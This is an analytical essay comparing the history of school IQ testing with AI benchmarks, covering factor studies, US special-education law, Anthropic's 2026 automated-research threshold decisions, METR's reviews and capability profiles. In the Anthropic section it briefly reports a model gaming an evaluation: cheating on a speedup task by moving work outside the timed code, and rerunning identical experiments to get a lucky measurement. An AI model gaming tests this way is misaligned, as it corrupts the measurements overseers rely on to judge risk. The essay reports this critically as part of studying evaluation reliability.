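Suppose that models of a certain size usually score 60% on tests of arithmetic and reading, and one of them scores 75% on arithmetic. If it scores that high on several arithmetic benchmarks, the method attributes the lead to greater arithmetic capability than its size would predict. If the lead appears on only one, the method attributes most of it to something peculiar to that benchmark, such as a leaked answer key. If the answers to all the arithmetic benchmarks had leaked, the method would wrongly attribute the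 lead to capability.

The study used public models whose sizes are known. Controlling for size lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explained only some of the agreement. Companies rarely publish the size of their leading models, so *One Capability or Many?* used release date instead. Release date accounted for about half of the variation on the first factor, and adjusting for it lowered that factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%. The adjustment also removes genuine progress, because newer models are better.

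*One Capability or Many?* then tested whether four benchmarks of professional work and tool use measure something that a general score misses. The four did not form a factor of their own. But when the study hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven, three factors did slightly better than one. The same was true for the eight academic benchmarks, so the scores seem to have more than one dimension, though not a separate one for professional work. The advantage is fragile, since it appeared with the linear methods that predicted best but reversed with methods based on decision trees, and only 96 model configurations had scores on all twelve benchmarks.

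Both studies assume that a benchmark relates to capability in the same way for every model. Sühr and colleagues doubt this, because companies train their models on different material. A model that has practised a question format is in Ben's position, and an equally capable model that has not is in Ana's. Unlike school psychologists, AI researchers can address this by training both models on the same practice material before the test. If one model still scores higher, familiarity with the format is a much less likely explanation.

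## How institutions limit reliance on one score

A valid test can still give the wrong result for a particular child, and an accurate score does not show which class would suit that child best. In 1975 the US Congress therefore restricted what schools could do with a score. AI companies have also begun to limit their reliance on benchmark results, mostly under rules they wrote themselves.

### The American law of 1975

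The Education for All Handicapped Children Act gave disabled children a right to a free public education suited to their needs. Congress passed it five years after the *Diana* settlement, while *Larry P.* was still in court. The act required that "no single procedure shall be the sole criterion" for choosing a child's educational programme. Schools also had to test children in their own language and avoid racial or cultural discrimination. Congress renamed the law the Individuals with Disabilities Education Act in 1990, and the present version applies the same rule to deciding whether a child has a disability.

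Suppose a nine-year-old scores 68 on an IQ test. Terman would have called her definitely feeble-minded. Today an American school normally needs a parent's consent before it evaluates her for the first time, and a team that includes her parents must look at several kinds of evidence. To classify her as intellectually disabled, the team must also find that she has trouble with everyday life, such as dressing, handling money or getting on with other people. The school must evaluate her again at least every three years, unless it and her parents agree not to. If her parents disagree with the result, they can ask for an independent evaluation, and the school must either pay for it or defend its own at a hearing. They can also challenge her placement before an impartial hearing officer and then in court, and she usually stays in her current class in the meantime.

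The evidence about everyday life was a response to a common complaint that some pupils seemed disabled only during school hours. A presidential committee named its 1969 report *The Six-Hour Retarded Child* after these pupils. The profession's IQ cutoff had also been very high. In 1959 the American Association on Mental Deficiency set it at one standard deviation below average, or about 85, and in 1973 it lowered the cutoff to two, or about 70. On a normal curve, that cut the share of people below the cutoff from 16% to about 2%.

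Requiring two kinds of evidence reduces false positives but misses more children who need help. With Dickson's standard error of 4.7 points, a child whose IQ would average 73 over many tests has a 26% chance of scoring below 70 on one test. If an assessment of everyday functioning is also wrong for one child in five, independently of the test, requiring both reduces her chance of being wrongly classified to about 5%. But a child who averages 67 and does have trouble with everyday life has a 74% chance of scoring below 70, and only a 59% chance of meeting both conditions. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much the special class would help her.

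### Whether schools followed the rule

Early research suggested that the team's evidence often mattered less than the teacher's referral. In *Probabilities Associated with the Referral to Placement Process*, Algozzine, Christenson and Ysseldyke (1982) found that American schools tested about 92% of the pupils whom teachers referred and placed about 73% of the tested pupils in special education, or about two-thirds of all those referred. Teachers may have referred the right children, but Ysseldyke and other colleagues also found little relationship between the evidence presented at placement meetings and the decisions made there. A team can comply with the sole-criterion rule by collecting several test results, even if it ignores them when making its decision.

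Schools also departed from the scores in the other direction, by not classing some low-scoring pupils as mentally retarded. MacMillan, Gresham and colleagues (1996), in *The Labyrinth of IDEA*, studied 43 referred pupils with IQs of 75 or below. The schools classed only six of them as mentally retarded and a larger number as learning disabled. Some of the 43 probably coped too well with everyday life to qualify as mentally retarded, but school staff also thought the label "learning disabled" was less harmful. Nationally, between 1976–77 and 2000–01, the number of pupils classed as mentally retarded fell from about 960,000 to about 620,000, while the number classed as learning disabled rose from about 800,000 to nearly 2.9 million.

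The learning-disability label brought back a formula. Federal regulations of 1977 defined the condition partly by a severe gap between a child's ability and achievement, and many states turned this into IQ minus a reading or mathematics score. Such a difference contains the chance errors of both tests. If each test has a reliability of 0.90 and the two correlate at 0.60, the reliability of the difference is

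(0.90 − 0.60) ÷ (1 − 0.60) = 0.75

The rule also tended to miss young children, who had not been at school long enough to fall far behind. In 2004 Congress barred states from requiring the formula. States must now allow schools to consider how a child responds to well-tested teaching. Witmer wanted to do something similar with the ten-year-old who did not know his letters.

Appeals help most where parents have the time and money to use them. In 2019 the US Government Accountability Office found that, in the states it examined, formal disputes were more common in very high-income school districts than in very low-income ones. Poor families may dispute placements less often because they are satisfied with them or because they can't pay a lawyer.

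The law changed practice, so a low IQ score alone no longer settles a placement, and parents can force a school to explain its decision. There is much weaker evidence that the teams' judgments were better than the scores.

### Anthropic's index in April 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, sets a threshold for automated AI research. In the April 2026 version, a model crossed the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if it dramatically accelerated AI progress, for example by doubling the pace. The aim was to notice the early stages of a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.

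Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests published on 7 April, applied this rule. Anthropic had previously used a set of research tasks to show that its models were well short of the threshold, but the new model beat the human reference level on every task. On one, it made a language-model training program run about 52 times faster, where a fourfold speedup counted as four to eight hours of skilled work. The model cheated in some attempts, once by moving work outside the timed part of the program, and Anthropic excluded those attempts. The remaining results were real, but a model that passes every task might be just below the threshold or far above it.

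Outside tests were also nearing the limit of what they could measure. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR put the model's time horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours.

Anthropic therefore examined the trend in its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, calculated from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It fitted one straight line to its best models' scores up to a chosen date and another to the scores after it, then divided the second slope by the first to get a slope ratio. If the index had risen by 10 points a year and then by 20, the ratio would be 2. Anthropic tried three dates and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3.

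The range is so wide partly because the later line is based on very few models. Suppose the earlier trend was 10 points a year, and a new model comes out two months after the last one with a score 4 points higher. That is a rate of 24 points a year, or 2.4 times the earlier trend. If the new score is 2 points too high, the true ratio is 1.2. Anthropic had few benchmarks hard enough to place Mythos Preview precisely, so some error was likely, and it warned that a different reasonable choice of benchmarks could change the result.

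Under Anthropic's reasoning, a flat trend in the index would have been good evidence that AI was not speeding up the company's research, while a steeper one was a reason to investigate. The index worked like the classroom test in Broward County, which selected children for a fuller examination but did not decide who was gifted.

### Why Anthropic judged the threshold not crossed

Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not caused a doubling. One was that the people behind the main advances had said in interviews that they made them with little help from AI. This was Anthropic's most direct evidence but the hardest to substantiate in public, because the details were commercially and scientifically sensitive. Another reason was that the bend in the trend reflected work done with earlier models, before anyone could know what Mythos Preview would contribute. That is correct, but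 it also means that the index could not rule out a doubling caused by Mythos Preview.

The third reason concerned productivity. Technical staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic answered that research also needs computing power to test ideas, and that doubling the pace of progress would take a roughly 40-fold productivity gain. If progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, a fourfold gain would then make progress about 1.3 times as fast. This conclusion depends heavily on the estimated relationship between productivity and progress, which is hard to measure at a single company.

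Staff had credited the model with several major research contributions in its first weeks. When Anthropic looked more closely, it found that these contributions were smaller than they first seemed or that people had done more of the work. Anthropic admitted that it had checked only the positive claims, so it could have missed contributions that nobody had reported.

The main reason was that Anthropic's staff had used the model extensively in their daily work, and it did not seem close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. One user found four factual errors in a tutorial the model had written, some of them after asking it to check its facts. In another case, the model ran about 160 extra experiments, mostly repeating identical code to try to get a lucky measurement. In a survey of 18 staff, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four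 others gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer made the final judgment. The company called this an informed decision but conceded that it was "inherently difficult to make its basis legible". It was less confident in this conclusion than in the one for any earlier model.

### The difficulty of checking such a judgment

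Anthropic had good reason to look beyond the index. A school psychologist who ignored a child's daily work because of one unusual score would make the mistake that the 1975 law was meant to prevent. But Anthropic was judging its own product, a conflict of interest similar to the one that had worried Binet about doctors, and outsiders could see only a few of the examples it based its judgment on.

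In May, METR (2026) published a review of the automated-research section in Anthropic's February risk report, which covered the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the report, which it thought did not support the conclusion by itself. METR said that the staff survey was too small, that its questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". In earlier research, METR had also found it difficult to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. The review did not cover Mythos Preview, but a survey of 18 people about that model has some of the same weaknesses.

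METR also objected that Anthropic had focused on full automation and neglected the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it replaced researchers. The April system card did consider this possibility but called it unlikely by default. A model that is a poor substitute for a senior scientist can still do enough routine programming to speed up the whole laboratory, so the many examples of bad judgment do not rule out a large acceleration.

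In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote more bluntly that Anthropic gathers data for each risk category and then decides by "vibes", though he added that this usually leads to good decisions. He asked Anthropic to explain what higher number would have changed its mind about the biological threshold. A company that names such a number in advance makes its decision easier to check, but it also returns to using a cutoff.

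### From April to November

The next models were no easier to judge. In June, METR (2026) tried Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit to the model's abilities, though it seemed roughly on trend. For Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and a staff interview. Using more benchmarks reduces the influence of any one, but here the company being assessed supplied the scores. In its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 later that month, METR (2026) said it had not set out to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds.

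In August, Anthropic said in a public risk report that AI was making its research faster, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a private version of the report that sounded less certain. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one indicator in the private report implied a factor of 1.97.

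The difference between 1.97 and 2 is like that between IQs of 71 and 70. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

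METR's fuller assessment followed the same day, 5 November, after about eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) report METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR ruled out growth in training compute as the explanation and guessed that the main cause was AI itself. It also warned that progress on messier tasks might have accelerated less, and that Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress.

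Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as about 1.3 to 3. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop the threshold is meant to detect.) That range is too wide to tell whether the true figure is above or below two. Mowshowitz also reports that the estimate from Anthropic's index rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 when the index included recent internal models. Outsiders who saw only the released models would have had a weaker case for acceleration.

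They also could not check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers move faster. This is a serious reason, because faster development elsewhere is part of the danger. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to say that evidence had been redacted.

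### The second amendment of 10 November

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 with a system card dated 9 November. Anthropic did not think the model had met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The card included a summary by METR (2026), which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text. METR found the model substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. Those observations dated from 23 September, before METR had finished its larger assessment.

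A day after the card, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public and had filed a prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October. It filed *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 2 November and a second amendment on 10 November. Zinner (2026) compares the three filings in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. In the first amendment, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the second, it wrote that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold", and it removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. It based the determination on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

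The card and the filing are consistent, because the card concerned one model and the filing concerned the company's progress as a whole. The threshold had also changed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists an updated version, and the policy now defines a doubling as two years of ordinary progress in one year. Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects such a doubling and automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it.

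Allowing for expectations makes sense because a benchmark trend changes only after the research behind it is finished. Anthropic warned in its original prospectus that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened, and admitted in the first amendment that this had already occurred. But a forecast is even harder to check than an observation. According to Zinner, the filing does not name the future models or give the size or date of the expected acceleration, and Anthropic redacted forecasts for future models.

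These events do not show that the April decision was wrong, because Anthropic had better AI tools in the autumn than in the spring and the threshold's wording had changed. Still, the index was a useful warning, even though it could not identify the cause. It showed a steeper trend seven months before Anthropic concluded that it had met the threshold, and that trend continued.

Crossing the threshold has different consequences from a school placement. Anthropic plans to record critical AI development work and use AI to look for suspicious behavior in it by people and models. It also plans more security research and alignment assessments, but the policy does not commit it to following its stricter industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. A parent who rejects a school's evaluation can demand a second one and take the dispute to an impartial officer, but no one has those rights in Anthropic's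 process. METR could publish its disagreement with Anthropic, without the redacted evidence, but it could not make the company change its decision.

### A profile of 18 demands

Institutions can rely less on a total score by adding human judgment to it, or they can report separate results without adding them up, as Thurstone wanted schools to do. ADeLe, the method that rates questions on 18 scales, reports separate results for AI systems. Eleven scales cover general abilities, such as attention, logical reasoning and judging what other people think. Five cover fields of knowledge, and the last two cover how unusual a question is and how much work it involves. A language model follows written descriptions of each level to rate questions from 0, meaning that the question does not require the ability at all, to 5 or more.

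A model's level on a scale is the demand at which it succeeds about half the time. This invented example uses four of the 18 scales:

| Scale | Model's level | Contract question | Chemistry question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and search | 2.5 | 4 | 1 |
| Logical reasoning | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Knowledge of natural sciences | 4.5 | 0 | 4 |
| Knowledge of social sciences | 3.5 | 2 | 0 |

In the contract question, the model must find two clauses in a long document that contradict each other. The question's ratings add up to 8, the same total as for the chemistry question. But the model meets every demand of the chemistry question, while the contract question requires much more attention than it can usually manage, so it will probably get only the chemistry question right.

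A computer program learns from past results how the 18 demands together affect a model's chance of success, then uses this to make forecasts. On new tasks, the forecasts distinguish solved questions from failed ones with 73% to 85% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. That is useful for choosing which tasks to give a model, but far from good enough to let a model do a dangerous task unchecked.

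The ratings also help show what a benchmark measures. The ADeLe researchers found that one set of civil-service examination questions, meant to test logical reasoning, also required specialised knowledge. If a model did badly on it, a developer could waste months trying to improve the model's reasoning when the problem was missing knowledge. However, the method depends on accurate ratings. If the language model that assigns them consistently underestimates how much attention long documents require, every profile will contain the same error.

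### A definition of AGI in ten parts

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, took their profile from human psychology. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which they defined as an AI that matches or exceeds the range and skill of a well-educated adult's thinking. To make this measurable, they used the hierarchy of human abilities that grew out of Carroll's work. They chose ten broad abilities, gave each up to ten points, and tested two OpenAI models:

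| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend reading a system's separate scores along with its total, because a system with a total of 90% could still be badly impaired if it could not learn something in one conversation and keep it for later ones. GPT-5's total suggests that it was more than halfway to AGI, but its separate scores show that it lacked this kind of memory, despite full marks in mathematics.

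Their definition is based on a description of how abilities vary among people, so Sühr and colleagues' objection to human tests applies to it. One human ability might correspond to several unrelated abilities in an AI system, or two human abilities might correspond to a single one. But the definition requires that a system can do the various things an educated adult can do. Whether it can is a reasonable question whatever causes the results, and asking it does not require assuming that models have g.

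### What a profile costs

Using more scores creates more chances to be misled. If each of 18 scores has an independent 5% chance of being misleadingly low, the chance that at least one is misleadingly low is 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or about 60%. School psychologists have the same problem with subtests, because nearly every child who takes enough of them will look weak at something. Differences between scores are also less reliable than the scores themselves, as with the learning-disability formula, so small peaks and dips in a profile mean very little.

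A profile is also not enough for a yes-or-no decision, because someone must still choose how to combine the scores. Hendrycks and colleagues chose to weight every ability equally. Leaving out long-term memory storage would raise GPT-5's total from 57% to 63%. Giving it 30% of the weight, and splitting the rest equally among the other nine abilities, would lower the total to 44%. Judging the system by its weakest ability would give it 0%.

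Each of those rules suits some purpose. A company that wants short reports written can ignore long-term memory, but one that wants an assistant to learn its business over a year cannot. Neither an average nor the weakest score is much use for judging dangerous abilities, because low scores in other areas do not make a model safer if it could help to build a biological weapon. Anthropic's policy therefore sets separate thresholds for different dangers. People still have to decide where to set each threshold and which evidence counts towards it.

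## How far the school precedent applies to AI systems

The school history is relevant to AI only if benchmark scores can go wrong for the same reasons as IQ scores did. The argument runs like this:

1. IQ scores misled schools, courts and governments in identifiable ways.
2. Those errors came from combining different results into one number and from putting the number to new uses.
3. AI benchmark scores also combine different results, and people also put them to new uses.
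4. So AI scores can mislead people in the same ways.

The first premise is true if it isn't taken to mean that schools judged children better without tests. Tests revealed ability that teachers had missed in Binet's pupil Germaine and in many pupils in Broward County.

The second premise is only partly true. Combining results caused some errors, as in the Chicago case, where the two girls' learning disabilities showed in the differences between their subtest scores but not in their total. But combining items also reduces chance error, because lucky and unlucky answers tend to cancel out. New uses caused other errors, as when Virginia's officials used a mental age as evidence for sterilising Carrie Buck. Some errors had neither cause. The Spanish-speaking children in *Diana* would have scored too low on any single test in English, even if their schools had used it only for its original purpose.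 For errors like these, someone has to show separately that the same cause affects AI scores.

### Whether AI scores share these features

AI scores combine different kinds of results. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) repeats an example from the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff. She notes that 80% accuracy might satisfy a botanist sorting irises, but someone about to eat a mushroom may want 99% or more. An average of the two scores gives a percentage point the same weight in both tasks.

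The uses of benchmarks have changed too. In the 1960s, they helped buyers compare computers. In the 1980s, DARPA sponsored shared tests of speech recognition and translation that stayed close to practical tasks. Later benchmarks, such as GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), had broader aims. By January 2021, Microsoft was calling its result on SuperGLUE, GLUE's harder successor, "an important milestone toward general AI". Sühr and colleagues found that the paper introducing another benchmark, MMLU-Pro, described three older benchmarks as measures of general intelligence, although their creators had never claimed this.

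According to *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (2025), investors, policymakers and journalists increasingly use benchmark scores as shorthand for how good a system is. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, add regulators, because the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust before they can be sold.

Using a test for a new purpose can be reasonable, but the new use needs its own evidence. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) describes how easily a step in the argument can be left out. A law firm might reason that a model did well on a set of legal questions, that a research tool built on it will therefore work, and that a lawyer will catch any remaining mistakes. One study may support the first step and another the last, but if they measured different systems or different work, together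 they do not justify buying the tool. Some companies advertised that the way they had built their legal research tools kept the answers free of invented content. A later evaluation found invented content in answers to more than 17% of queries.

With the second premise corrected, the argument supports only a modest conclusion. SWE-bench Verified and BBQ had already shown, independently of the school precedent, that AI scores can mislead. The history of testing in schools suggests where to look for errors, but it can't show how common or large they are.

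Pesce (2026) draws a much stronger conclusion in *Evaluating Intelligence*, arguing that human and machine testing are failing for the same reasons, including saturation and the tendency of any measure to become a target, because both try to measure the same general intelligence. This doesn't follow, because a speech transcription test can also become saturated or turn into a target, even though it doesn't test general intelligence.

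### How values enter a benchmark

Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li call intelligence a "thick" concept, meaning that the word both describes and praises, as "healthy" and "open-minded" do. Someone who designs an intelligence test must therefore decide which abilities deserve to count as intelligence, and facts alone can't settle that. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li argue that benchmark designers make similar value judgments when they choose tasks and standards of validity, and that early choices influence later research.

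GLUE is a good test of their claim about tasks. Its designers asked colleagues to suggest tasks, received 30 suggestions, and dropped some because of licensing problems, complicated formats or too little room for improvement. Even if a licensing problem is a practical matter rather than an ethical one, the resulting omissions have consequences. GLUE has no task on detecting toxic language, so wanting to lead its ranking gives a developer no reason to work on that. HELM, a later benchmark, includes such a task because its designers openly chose tasks for their social importance.

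The choice of tasks can also change the impression a score gives. In early 2025 leading models did badly on Humanity's Last Exam while chatbots were scoring above 90% on popular tests, according to the University of Sydney's *AI is failing ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*. Both results could be accurate, given how the organisers had screened the exam's questions. The screening suited researchers who wanted room to measure progress, but it was little help to a hospital with routine questions. The argument is weaker for narrow benchmarks, where the purpose largely determines the tasks, as when a court wants a program to transcribe hearings.

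The second claim concerns what counts as evidence that a test is valid. Psychologists defend IQ tests by pointing to school results, jobs and health, which they chose because people care about them. Machine-learning researchers often test a model only on examples set aside from the collection they used to train it, so the result is limited by what that collection contains. About 45% of ImageNet's images in 2011 came from the United States, and only about 1% each from China and India. A high score was therefore better evidence about American photographs than about Indian ones. Whether that evidence was good enough depended on who would use the model and how much a mistake would harm them. The worse the consequences of an error, the more evidence one should demand, which philosophers call the argument from inductive risk.

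The choice of standard is harder to avoid with DecodingTrust-Fair, a benchmark of bias. It gives a model details such as a person's age, education, race and gender, and the model has to predict whether that person earns more than $50,000 a year. The model's score gets worse if its predictions differ between groups. Desai and colleagues found that scores on this benchmark correlated negatively with scores on knowledge benchmarks, and that this correlation was stronger than the one with other bias benchmarks. They suggest that a model that has learned more about real inequality may score worse. More data on scores cannot settle whether such a model is biased or merely accurate.

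Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li argue that once researchers have chosen the tasks and standards, they should judge the results on evidence alone.

### How early choices limit later ones

The third claim is about path dependence, where an early choice makes the alternatives harder to adopt later. In schools, a low score could put a child in a class that taught less and so cause the poor work it had predicted. In AI, a method that does badly on popular benchmarks may get too little money and effort to improve. Raji and colleagues describe how the focus on chess in the 1960s led researchers to concentrate on programs that searched many moves ahead and neglect other problems. Similarly, seven of eight GLUE tasks involved matching sequences of text, which suits transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's language models.

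*The Benchmarking Epistemology* also warns that a dominant benchmark favours methods that already fit its quirks. Eriksson and colleagues cite a study which found that only a small minority of 3,765 benchmarks became widely used. But Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li acknowledge that nobody knows whether other methods would have done as well with the same resources. Language models have since proved new theorems, so the favoured methods have at least been productive.

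Individual benchmarks also seem to lose influence faster than IQ tests. OpenAI preferred SWE-bench Verified for only about eighteen months, whereas Akbay notes that the content and format of the main IQ scales have hardly changed in a century. However, a replacement benchmark may still reward the same kind of system.

### Earlier objections to "intelligence" and "general"

*The Problem with Intelligence* (Cave, 2020) traces the belief that cleverer people should rule from Plato and Aristotle through colonialism to IQ testing. Cave suggests this history still affects AI. It may lead people to exaggerate the importance of intelligence, discourage women and black people from entering the field, and encourage the hope that technology will master nature. It may also draw attention to the threat AI poses to lawyers rather than to poorer people who are more likely to be harmed, and make people fear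 that clever machines will dominate them.

Cave offers several of these effects as hypotheses, and they concern the idea of intelligence more than any particular score. His history is most useful as a warning about calling a score "intelligence". If Artificial Analysis called its Intelligence Index a benchmark average, the models would rank in the same order, but readers might expect less of the index.

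Raji and colleagues object to calling benchmarks "general". They compare such benchmarks to a museum in a children's book that claims to hold everything in the world. They are right that a benchmark cannot cover everything, however many tasks are added. But performance on a sample of tasks can still help predict performance on others, as an opinion poll helps predict the views of people it did not survey, and the factor studies suggest that benchmark scores do this to some extent. Raji and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful, but recommend keeping them to well-defined tasks and studying broader abilities with other methods, such as analysing a system's errors.

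*On the Measure of a Model* (2025) develops these objections by questioning whether any fixed set of tasks can reliably represent intelligence. Branford and Kraft are more concerned with who loses, including small laboratories and users who are poorly represented in the data. The computer scientist Sanmi Koyejo is more hopeful in Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail*. He says that psychologists also started with traits that seemed impossible to measure and developed methods for inferring them from patterns in test results.

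### How a model differs from a pupil

A tester can give a model the same question thousands of times and start afresh each time, whereas a school could test a child only a few times, and practice changed the result. Averaging 100 independent runs cuts the chance variation in a score to a tenth of that in a single run, but it doesn't correct errors in the answer key. Testers can also change one detail at a time, which is useful because, according to *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025), AI systems can be very sensitive to small changes that were not designed to confuse them.

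Companies can also copy a model, and its faults with it. Suppose a hundred hospitals each hire a different doctor, and each doctor has an independent 5% chance of a dangerous gap in knowledge that exams missed. On average, five hospitals will be affected. If all the hospitals use one model with the same 5% chance of such a gap, the average is still five, but there is a 95% chance that no hospital is affected and a 5% chance that all of them are.

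A company may test a different model from the one its customers get. Branford and Kraft quote Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, who said the company's Llama 4 team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results.

Developers can train a model for a test far more thoroughly than a tutor can coach a child. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) describes a concern that developers who treated IQ as the goal might train systems separately for each subtest instead of improving their general ability. Developers may also be involved in creating the test. OpenAI funded the creation of FrontierMath, and the public did not learn of this until the company released its o3 model. Branford and Kraft report that OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train on the problems. Outsiders had no good way to check whether it kept the agreement, though this does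 not show that the company broke it.

A wrong score also harms different people. A child who scored too low could lose years of reading lessons. A model has no claim to schooling, so a wrong score harms users and the public instead. People may rely on a tool that fails them if its score is too high. A score that is too low may lead them to pass over a useful tool, and a small company may lose customers it deserved. On tests of dangerous abilities, a score that is too low is the worse mistake, because a company might then release the model without enough safeguards.

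### Whether models are more uneven than children

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) cites an experiment in which AI improved management consultants' work on some tasks but made it worse on others that looked similar. A model can therefore be very good on average and still be hard to use, because people can't tell where it will fail. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) adds that models fail in unfamiliar ways, such as persisting with a bad strategy, so experience with people is a poor guide to what a model will do.

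On *AwarenessBench* (2026), the best model beat all three groups of people on nine of thirteen mental functions. But models were much weaker at self-awareness and at monitoring their own thinking than at social awareness. The study also reports an average range of 45 points for models and 9 for people, but this contrast is less informative because it seems to compare individual models with group averages, which hide the differences between people.

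Other evidence suggests that AI systems share much the same strengths and weaknesses. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated eight abilities for several systems. Language and factual memory were usually among the strongest. Planning and object permanence (the understanding that things still exist when out of sight) were among the weakest. The systems differed mainly in their overall level of ability.

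AI models may have uneven abilities compared with people but share the same strengths and weaknesses as each other. If so, a single score works fairly well for comparing two models but badly for comparing a model with a person. A child who speaks fluently can usually plan a simple errand, but a fluent model may not be able to. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) therefore proposes reporting what percentage of people a system outperforms on each of ten mental faculties.

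### Was the number at fault, or the people who used it?

One objection to the argument is that the history is evidence against bad uses of scores, not against adding results together. Cave himself says that misuse does not discredit all of psychometrics. Carrie Buck's sterilisation would have been wrong whatever number officials had used, and Broward County used IQ scores to admit more poor children to gifted classes.

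This is a good answer to anyone who rejects all total scores, but some of the faults were in the score itself. Brigham withdrew his ranking because he had added together results that did not all measure the same thing. Designers such as Terman also chose questions partly because their results agreed with those of the other questions. According to Curry, in *IQ tests are back and as dangerous as ever*, the questions that were kept measure a narrow analytical ability and do not predict prudence or social intelligence. People still read the result as a measure of intelligence in general. Akbay's charge of circular validation also concerns the research itself, not its political uses.

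A total score can also make misuse easier, because it hides details that might have made an official hesitate. Reynolds makes the same point about AI, that an average can erase differences that a later decision depends on. Combining results is reasonable when those differences do not matter, as when a researcher wants to know whether models have improved broadly since GPT-4.

### Is a rough number better than none?

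The other objection is that people have to choose between models somehow, and a rough score is better than advertising or guesswork. The history of benchmarks supports this. According to Raji and colleagues, researchers adopted shared tests in the 1980s partly because of a complaint that attractive theories were distracting the field from performance.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* accepts that a higher score is usually evidence of a better model. Epoch AI's median correlation of 0.68 between rankings in different fields suggests how strong this evidence is. If scores are normally distributed, whichever of two randomly chosen models scores higher in one field will also score higher in another about three times in four. That is much better than chance, but the advantage shrinks when the two models' scores are close.

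The objection is right that a rough number is better than none, but buyers seldom have to choose between the two, because whoever calculated the total already had the separate results. Publishing both takes little extra work and lets a hospital look at the results it needs. The HELM paper, which reports many separate measures, also accepts that a single score can sometimes simplify a decision. A rough number does the most harm when it replaces a check that people would otherwise have made, such as trying the model on their own work.

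### Which lessons carry over

The lessons from school testing that rest on arithmetic or logic apply unchanged to AI systems. Two systems with different strengths can get the same total score, and a small lead can be due to luck. A score also does not show what caused it, and using it for a new purpose requires new evidence that it suits that purpose.

School findings that depend on how test-takers behave have to be checked again for AI systems. Reasoning scores at eleven predicted English children's examination results at sixteen, but that isn't evidence of whether a benchmark predicts how well a model works in a hospital. The *Diana* case shows that a test can be unfair to some test-takers, but only experiments with models can show which models a benchmark favours. Researchers also need new measurements of how uneven models' abilities are and how much popular benchmarks influence research.

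The school disputes about heredity and age norms have no clear counterpart in AI, and neither does the practical limit on retesting pupils. Self-confirming placement has only a loose parallel in the neglect of some research methods. The American safeguards of 1975 protect the child who takes the test, whereas safeguards for AI scores would have to protect patients, customers and others who rely on a model that somebody else tested.
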